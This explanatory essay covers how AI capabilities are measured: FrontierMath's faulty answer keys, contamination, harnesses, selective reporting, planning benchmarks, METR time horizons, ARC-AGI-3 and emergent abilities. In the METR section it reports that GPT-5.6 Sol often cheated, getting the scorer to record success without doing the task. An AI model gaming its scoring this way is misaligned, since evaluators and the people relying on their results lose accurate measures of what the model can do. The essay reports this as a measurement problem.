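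Many FrontierMath problems turned out to be faulty. According to 量子位, OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version, v2, on 12 June, after fixing 135 problems and removing 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on v2 and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

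The audit casts doubt on an earlier estimate. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. It estimated that this share would level off below 70% with further runs. But Epoch AI later fixed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, so only 57% had needed no change. The two 57% figures may match partly by coincidence, since a corrected problem did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain some of the apparent limit on the models.

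In September 2026, Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, citing an Epoch AI run that started on 29 September.

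In November 2026, Epoch AI still presented v2 as the current version and had not added a fifth tier. It has instead built benchmarks from problems that nobody had solved. According to the 31 July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), *FrontierMath: Open Problems* had 50 such problems, of which AI had solved three. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none.

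These newer tests drop part of the classic format, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes as text-only questions with easily graded answers that human experts could find within hours. Models now do too well on most tests of this kind. The article recommends dropping at least one of these features, for example by using images, longer tasks, work that needs human judges, or problems beyond current human ability. These alternatives all cost more than writing another set of exam questions.

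### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model recalls answers it could not have worked out, its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes benchmark saturation both to real improvement and to the likely inclusion of many test sets in training data. A high score alone can't show how much each contributed.

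One way to test whether models have memorised a benchmark is to write new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models scored almost as well as before. GSM-Symbolic, published by Apple researchers the same year, changes the names and numbers in existing GSM8K problems. Scores varied between versions of the same problem and usually fell. When the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, some models lost most of their accuracy. OpenAI's o1-preview had a much smaller but still noticeable drop.

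Those results describe models from 2024, and there is less evidence about newer ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's article on classic benchmarks reported that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, though the question is something of a trick and people get it wrong too. Models had come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a collection of questions meant to catch careless reasoning. The article described such lapses as increasingly hard to find.

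Keeping problems private helps, but OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's answers. Comparing scores on those problems with scores on the held-out ones is a way to check whether this access gave its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, but on Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it hadn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but only 20 Tier 4 problems were held out, so the standard error on the 55% is about 11 points and the comparison could miss a fairly large advantage.

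Keeping a benchmark's problems private also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could not inspect the FrontierMath problems, and about a year and a half passed before anyone announced how many were faulty.

### Wrong answer keys and lucky answers

If a fraction *e* of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, and a model correctly solves a fraction *a* of the problems, its reported score will be roughly *a*(1 − *e*). A model that correctly solves 90% of the problems will score about 60% if a third of the answer key is wrong. Someone who sees scores level off at 60% might conclude that the models have stopped improving.

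A mistake in a question can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. One of FrontierMath's public problems had an answer key that didn't match the question, because its author had misstated the problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists this error among its corrections. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

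A benchmark may need more than one audit. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying software developers to screen an earlier benchmark and remove the bad problems, leaving 500. In February 2026, it reported on a new audit of 138 of these that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that would reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 may be much lower, because OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious. The company also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and recommended that developers stop reporting the score.

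When auditors use AI models to find mistakes in a benchmark, the models will mostly flag problems where their own answers disagree with the answer key. If the models made the same mistake as the key's author, the auditors may miss it.

A model can also reach the right answer without the reasoning a problem is supposed to test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 40% may mean that it knows only 20%. FrontierMath's answers are too varied for blind guessing to work, but a model may find a pattern in small cases and assume that it continues. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allow models to consult the literature, and finding the preprint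 was a useful research skill, but it was not the skill the problem was meant to measure.

Testers can avoid this by grading the argument as well as the answer. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, did so in October with ten problems and five systems. It also deducted points for incorrect answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they could not solve it. The marking took 30 expert reviewers two days, which would be hard to repeat for every new model on hundreds of problems. A proof in Lean needs no such panel, but writing one can take a lot of work. The written proof of OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

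### Harnesses and repeated attempts

First Proof's results also show how much the harness can contribute. Astra solved seven of the ten problems when the organisers queried it directly, at a total cost of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, a gap of two is small, so the difference in ability is much less certain than the difference in cost.

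Developers often report higher scores than outside testers do. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI could not reproduce the company's figures. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more test-time compute. The two organisations had also used different sets of problems.

Technical faults can lower a score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 private problems, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. Solving all eight would have raised Grok 4's official score from 2% to about 19%, though nothing suggests that it would have done so.

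Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow. The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance of success in one attempt. Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance on every problem, its pass@10 will be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@10 will still be 10%. Real models fall between these cases. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the ChatGPT web application and six in Epoch AI's own harness. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, or 17%, compared with 13% for either run alone.

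Running every model in the same published harness makes comparisons fairer, but limits that were ample for last year's models can lower the scores of this year's. Epoch AI increased its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were running out of tokens more often, and then reran only some recent, high-scoring models. Part of any rise in the record score across that date could therefore come from the larger budget.

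### Selective reporting

A developer that runs a test several times can publish the best result. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 41 problems. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points. The best of five runs will average about 59%, which is 9 points too high, even if every run is conducted honestly.

The problem is worse when a company also chooses the questions. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. It had posed 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so the success rate was about 9%. The company did not release data on which problems its agents had failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the 372 were typical of the list or mostly the easier ones.

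In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that announcements of solved problems cannot replace systematic study. Their benchmark fixes the problems in advance and gives each model one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for a score of 3%. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI kept the official score at 3%, though a press release could have led with five solutions to important open problems.

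Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose these 68 largely by his own judgment of which were significant and difficult. A model must write its solution in Lean within the budget, so some failures may come from trouble formalising a solution rather than finding one.

### Turning a benchmark into a forecasting question

The Manifold question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* is more precise than most. It covers results up to 31 December 2025, names Epoch AI's website as the source and specifies pass@1. Traders could bet on ranges 10 percentage points wide. Gemini 3 Pro's 19%, the record reported around the deadline, corresponds to nine of the 48 private problems. One more correct answer would have raised the score to 20.8%, in the next range.

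On 23 January 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded old answers to one, reran stronger models on the other, and raised several scores, including some for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December. If a single problem could change how a forecasting question resolves, the question should specify whether corrections made after the deadline count.

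The move to v2 could matter much more. On the corrected version, the answer to "Will any model score 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026?" is yes, since Claude Fable 5 later reached 90.2%. Epoch AI fixed or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If the answer key was wrong for six or more of them, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored below 90% on the original version. LEAP's rule of falling back on the April 2025 version protects forecasters from an easier or harder replacement, but it could also preserve the old mistakes. A better rule would keep the original problems that were sound and accept corrections to the others.

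Forecasting questions about open problems will need a rule for contamination. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 Erdős problems when Epoch AI chose them, but solutions will gradually enter training data. Epoch AI says it can exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. If ten of the problems had been solved by then, and a new model solved those ten and two others, it would score 12 out of 68 (18%) with all the problems counted, or 2 out of 58 (3%) with the ten excluded. Forecasters need to know which figure will settle the question before they give a probability.

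## How planning is measured

Most of the benchmarks described so far compare one final answer with an answer key. Plans need a different test, because many sequences of actions can reach the same goal. Researchers test planning with formal puzzles whose rules are fully encoded in a program, with software tasks that take skilled people hours, and with games whose rules the player has to discover.

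### Block stacking and disguised words

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on the kinds of problem that appear in the International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. The prompt gives the model these rules in ordinary English, a solved example, and a new starting position and goal. Software translates the model's answer into a formal notation, and a plan checker executes it one action at a time. The plan fails if any action breaks a rule or if the final position doesn't match the goal.

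In one problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and put orange on red. This plan passes the checker but takes six actions, while the shortest plan leaves red where it is and takes four. PlanBench scores the ability to find optimal plans separately. It also tests whether a model can check a plan, predict the result of a series of actions, and replan after an unexpected change.

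A model might do well at Blocksworld just because its training data included a lot of text about stacking things. The "Mystery" version keeps every problem the same but replaces the familiar words with misleading ones, such as "feast" for "unstack". A conventional planning program uses only the structure of the problem, so the new words don't affect it.

Early language models did much worse on Mystery Blocksworld than on ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 34% of the 600 ordinary problems, which had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 actions. By mid-2024 the best score on the ordinary problems was 63%, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but no model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

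*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 within a week of its release. The model solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the Mystery ones. The researchers also wrote a version with random strings for names, in case the Mystery wording had leaked into the training data, and o1-preview solved 37% of that. Earlier models had scored zero.

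The improvement was limited. On 110 larger problems, with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 24% even with the ordinary words. The researchers also altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a complete plan that couldn't work for 54. Running o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

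### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of PlanBench's designers, is the best-known advocate of the view that language models don't plan by themselves. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowing about actions from arranging them in a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Language models have a lot of information about what people do at weddings, for example, so someone who asks for a wedding plan and never carries it out may wrongly assume that the plan works.

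The disguised words are the main evidence, because a system that worked out the consequences of each action should do equally well whatever the actions are called. Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that a language model takes about the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it can't be searching through more possibilities when a problem has more of them. GPT-4 was also no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised and revised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, which involve colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, because it rejected correct answers it had happened to find. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) says the models instead do "universal approximate retrieval", which means producing something close to the plans in their training data.

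As a remedy, he proposes a loop called LLM-Modulo. The language model suggests a plan, an external checker tests it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. Any plan the checker accepts is guaranteed to be correct, provided the checker's rules describe the world correctly. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a checker also improved o1's results.

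Reasoning models weaken the point about time, since they can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati largely accepted this in 2024, when they described o1 as apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner". The remaining objections are that such models offer no guarantees, cost far more than a conventional planner, and may not be doing what their written reasoning suggests. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, argues that intermediate tokens can improve answers without meaning what they appear to mean to a human reader. If so, a chain of thought that looks like careful planning is weak evidence of planning, and researchers have to rely on whether the plans work.

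### Newer planning results

The newest models do well on that test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The models used no tools, and a plan checker tested every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. The "disguised" column gives the results with all names replaced by random strings.

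| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (older standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains and never recognised the other four. It might, for example, identify a problem about meaningless strings as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, a drop of 7% in the recognised domains and 5% in the unrecognised ones. If recognition explained the model's success, the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognised domains. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only retrieves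 familiar plans.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the conventional planners is less secure, because it comes from two domains with very repetitive solutions, Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems in those domains, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. The planners typically needed only seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Any valid plan counted, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

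Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents these results, with somewhat different figures for Gemini, under the name "PlanBench". The original PlanBench problems have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477. A forecaster who didn't know this could mistake GPT-5's score of 47% (21 of the 45 Blocksworld problems) for a steep decline from o1-preview's 98% on the original problems.

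La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, running newer models on parts of PlanBench itself. Without outside help, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. It would be surprising if GPT-5.4 were really worse at this than o1-preview was in 2024. Developers can choose how much reasoning GPT-5.4 does, and La Malfa and colleagues don't report the setting. They also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, grade the answers instead of using a plan checker. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for a task differed by an average of 7 percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gap between the two models, but it is a good reason to prefer a plan checker. When GPT-5.4 instead translated each problem into formal notation for a conventional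 planner, the combination solved every Mystery problem.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. They work at Google DeepMind, so this is the company's own evaluation. Their Blocksworld problems ask the model to dig certain target blocks out of tall towers and stack them up. In the main experiments, each target is in a separate tower, so a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

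shortest plan = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target except the bottom one takes two actions to place. If three targets are under three, two and four blocks respectively, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, whereas LAMA had serious difficulty at about 25. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

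In the experiment where Bohnet and colleagues varied the number of targets, Gemini produced a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan 21% of the time, so only about a third of its valid plans were as short as possible. These results are less impressive than their description of Gemini as tracking the optimum with "near-perfect precision". When each tower held two targets and simple digging worked less well, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. This suggests that the model uses a good strategy for one type of problem and a wasteful one when the type changes.

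A single planning score may also hide more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 small open models 1,040 questions about formal planning problems and looked for patterns in the answers. The best simple explanation had two abilities. One covers immediate matters, such as whether an action is allowed now and what it will change. The other covers the whole problem, such as whether a goal is reachable at all and what must happen on the way to it. Success needs both, so their model multiplies the chances:

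P(correct) = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

Here *θ* is a model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. A model with a 90% chance on the immediate part and a 20% chance on the other will be right 18% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved ability on the immediate part but barely affected ability on the other. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for far larger frontier systems. But it could explain why some studies report rapid progress and others report hardly any.

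All these tests give the model a complete and accurate list of rules. The couple planning a wedding in the earlier example have no such list. Part of their work is to find out which guests will cancel and what the caterer has left out of the quote.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution has 2^*N* − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

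Reasoning models did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. They also wrote fewer reasoning tokens on the puzzles they couldn't solve. Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, even though the models no longer had to discover a method. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps.

Critics objected to the length of the required answers. Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that models often cut a long list of moves short, explaining that they wanted "to avoid making this too long". Scoring this as a failure of reasoning mistakes unwillingness to write out every move for inability to work them out. But the comment also concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well before they would have run out of tokens, so length limits alone can't explain the collapse.

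Small errors might explain some of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete an 11-move puzzle 90% of the time and a 255-move puzzle 8% of the time. A graph of those results would show a collapse even though the model's skill at each move stayed the same. This can't explain the results for River Crossing, where the Apple researchers reported that most failures began with three pairs, a puzzle that needs only 11 moves.

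Some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. With a boat for three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. They replied that this didn't affect their main finding, because the models were already failing at three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles, leaving out the unsolvable versions of River Crossing. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, but they solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, since a small puzzle can be harder than a large one with a repetitive solution.

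Newer models can solve much harder planning problems. GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems that La Malfa and colleagues gave it. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of Corrêa and colleagues' lift-operation problems, so a language model can produce a long, correct answer. But newer models can still fail suddenly. When Bohnet and colleagues made their problems larger in every dimension at once, Gemini 3 Pro went from perfect plans to no valid plans, with little decline in quality in between. The Apple paper seems to have been right about how performance collapsed in the models of its time, but wrong to suggest that the point of collapse revealed a lasting limit.

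### METR's time horizon

Puzzles with thousands of moves are long only in a narrow sense, because every move is of the same kind. METR's time horizon, mentioned earlier, is an attempt to measure performance on long tasks that people do for a living, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take. This gives each task a length in human working time. Where nobody has completed a task, METR estimates the length.
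2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, and a scoring procedure marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR plots success against the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight hours to 16.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

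The curve for a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls with each doubling of length. The 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−1.39/*β*). If *h* is four hours and *β* is 0.6, it is about 48 minutes. A system that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks is therefore reliable only on much shorter ones.

The hours refer to how long a task takes a person. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure doesn't mean it can work unattended for four hours on any task. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that software can usually score. Planning is only part of what they require. A person may need eight hours because the task involves a lot of reading, and a model may fail because it lacks one piece of technical knowledge.

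METR's larger difficulty is a shortage of long tasks, which are expensive to write and take a skilled person days each to time. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond the data, and that length depends largely on the curve's slope, *β*. If the curve is at 65% for 16-hour tasks, it crosses 50% at 67 hours with a *β* of 0.3 and at about 280 hours with a *β* of 0.15.

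When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, meaning that it got the scoring procedure to record a success without doing the task as intended. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, and over 270 hours under a more lenient treatment that gave the model credit for work it didn't do. METR didn't consider the results robust. Even the strict figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. Cheating can itself take planning, but not the kind the tasks were designed to measure. A forecasting question about time horizons needs to specify how cheating is counted at least as much as it needs to specify a success rate.

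### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can discover the rules and the goal, which formal planning problems state in advance. The system sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, with no instructions. It has to try the actions to learn what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels build on what it learned in earlier ones. The score depends partly on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so a system that tries everything at random scores badly.

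People can solve all the games. At launch, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from all developers alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's context-management features, which control what a model keeps from its earlier work when the full record becomes too long to use.

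Both results are valid, but the 62.7% is the figure to compare with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% is better evidence of what someone could do with Astra and suitable software. The gap of 37 percentage points also suggests that Astra's remaining trouble was more in keeping track of what it had already discovered than in working out what to do next. Even the higher score is for small, self-contained games, where a bad experiment wastes a few moves and not part of someone's wedding budget.

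### What would count as a planning breakthrough

An 80% time horizon of eight hours would be a *threshold crossing*, because LEAP's organisers asked about it in advance. Forecasters could still disagree about whether a model had reached it if the result was near the edge of METR's task set. Beating the winner of the planning competition would be an equally clear target, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 245 to 234 counts as a crossing only if someone had specified those domains and time limits before the test. The answer to a question about whether an AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 depends entirely on which harness the question allows.

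The best candidate for a trend break is o1-preview's result on Mystery Blocksworld. Researchers had tested new models on PlanBench for two years, and none had reached 5% before o1-preview scored 53%. The rise from GPT-4.1's 20 problems to GPT-5's 205 in Corrêa and colleagues' study is just as striking, but the table omits the OpenAI reasoning models released between o1 and GPT-5, so it can't show when the improvement came. ARC-AGI-3 was only six months old in September, too new to have a long-established trend to break. METR's series is longer, but its newest values are the least certain.

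The training behind o1 is also the clearest *new method*, since ordinary language models had failed on the same disguised problems. Connecting a language model to a conventional planner is a method too, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but the planner did the planning. OpenAI's context management for ARC-AGI-3 may qualify if it also helps on tasks other than these games.

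None of these results is a landmark comparable to a famous proof in mathematics, because planning has no equivalent of the Riemann Hypothesis, a single problem that specialists agreed long ago was the one to solve. Still, the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", which is some evidence that expert opinion has shifted.

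## How a jump is told apart from a steady trend

On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview did far better than any earlier model. Language models' ability to plan may have jumped, or they may have been getting steadily better at individual steps until they were reliable enough to finish whole plans. The scores alone can't show which happened. Researchers have argued over the same ambiguity since 2022, when the usual way to improve a language model was to make it bigger.

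### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (individual calculations).

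Techniques could be emergent too. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only if the model had been trained with more than about 10²³ operations. A researcher who tried this on small models would have had good reason to give up on it, although today's reasoning models developed from it. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and several times as much training computation.

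Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that emergent abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, which give an answer either full credit or none. With metrics that give partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. Stanford HAI's account of the work reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence.

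Small error rates compound over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If one mistake ruins a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, has a *p*²⁰ chance of completing it.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 67% |

If each row were a new generation of models, someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost none and then a surge, while someone who recorded individual steps would see the error rate fall steadily, by half or a little more each generation.

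*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a real case of this kind when it tested 19 models on multi-step problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero for models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply above that level. But the last step in one group of problems was simple division, which few people would call an emergent ability. The weaker models had probably made mistakes in earlier steps and carried them forward.

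### Why the dispute continues

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that among small models, the larger ones gave the correct answer more probability even though their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer. They also couldn't use it to predict the scale at which a jump would occur.

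Another reply is that people usually want the whole task done. A tax return with 19 correct entries out of 20 is of little use, so the jump from 12% to 67% is real for the user, even if the underlying ability improved steadily. Partial credit can also be a poor measure of reasoning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises one of the smooth metrics, which counts how many symbols would have to change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct sum is 2,000, this metric ranks 9,000, which has one wrong digit, above 1,999, which has four wrong digits but is off by only 1.

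Some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and compared their test results with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Results on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points. On an addition task, the models fell into separate clusters even on a continuous metric, which suggests that some runs had learned a general method and others had not. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at a given difficulty, whatever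 the metric, unless it has a minimum number of layers.

Researchers also disagree about what larger models have gained. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes some who attribute the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language, and learning from examples in the prompt, combined. In October 2026, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the sudden appearance of these abilities as contested.

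A forecaster needs something measurable beforehand that predicts the jump. The Korean study tested accuracy at each step as a predictor, fitting a regression to all but the five best models and using it to predict how those five would do. Training loss is another candidate, but a forecaster learns where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it. Both approaches also assume that developers keep training models in much the same way, so a regression fitted to the language models of mid-2024 would have contained no information about the effect of reinforcement learning on o1.

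### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Even a smooth metric is useful only while the test is neither too easy nor too hard. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to follow progress for longer by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

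score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared as long as other models' scores link the tests. The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. In the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

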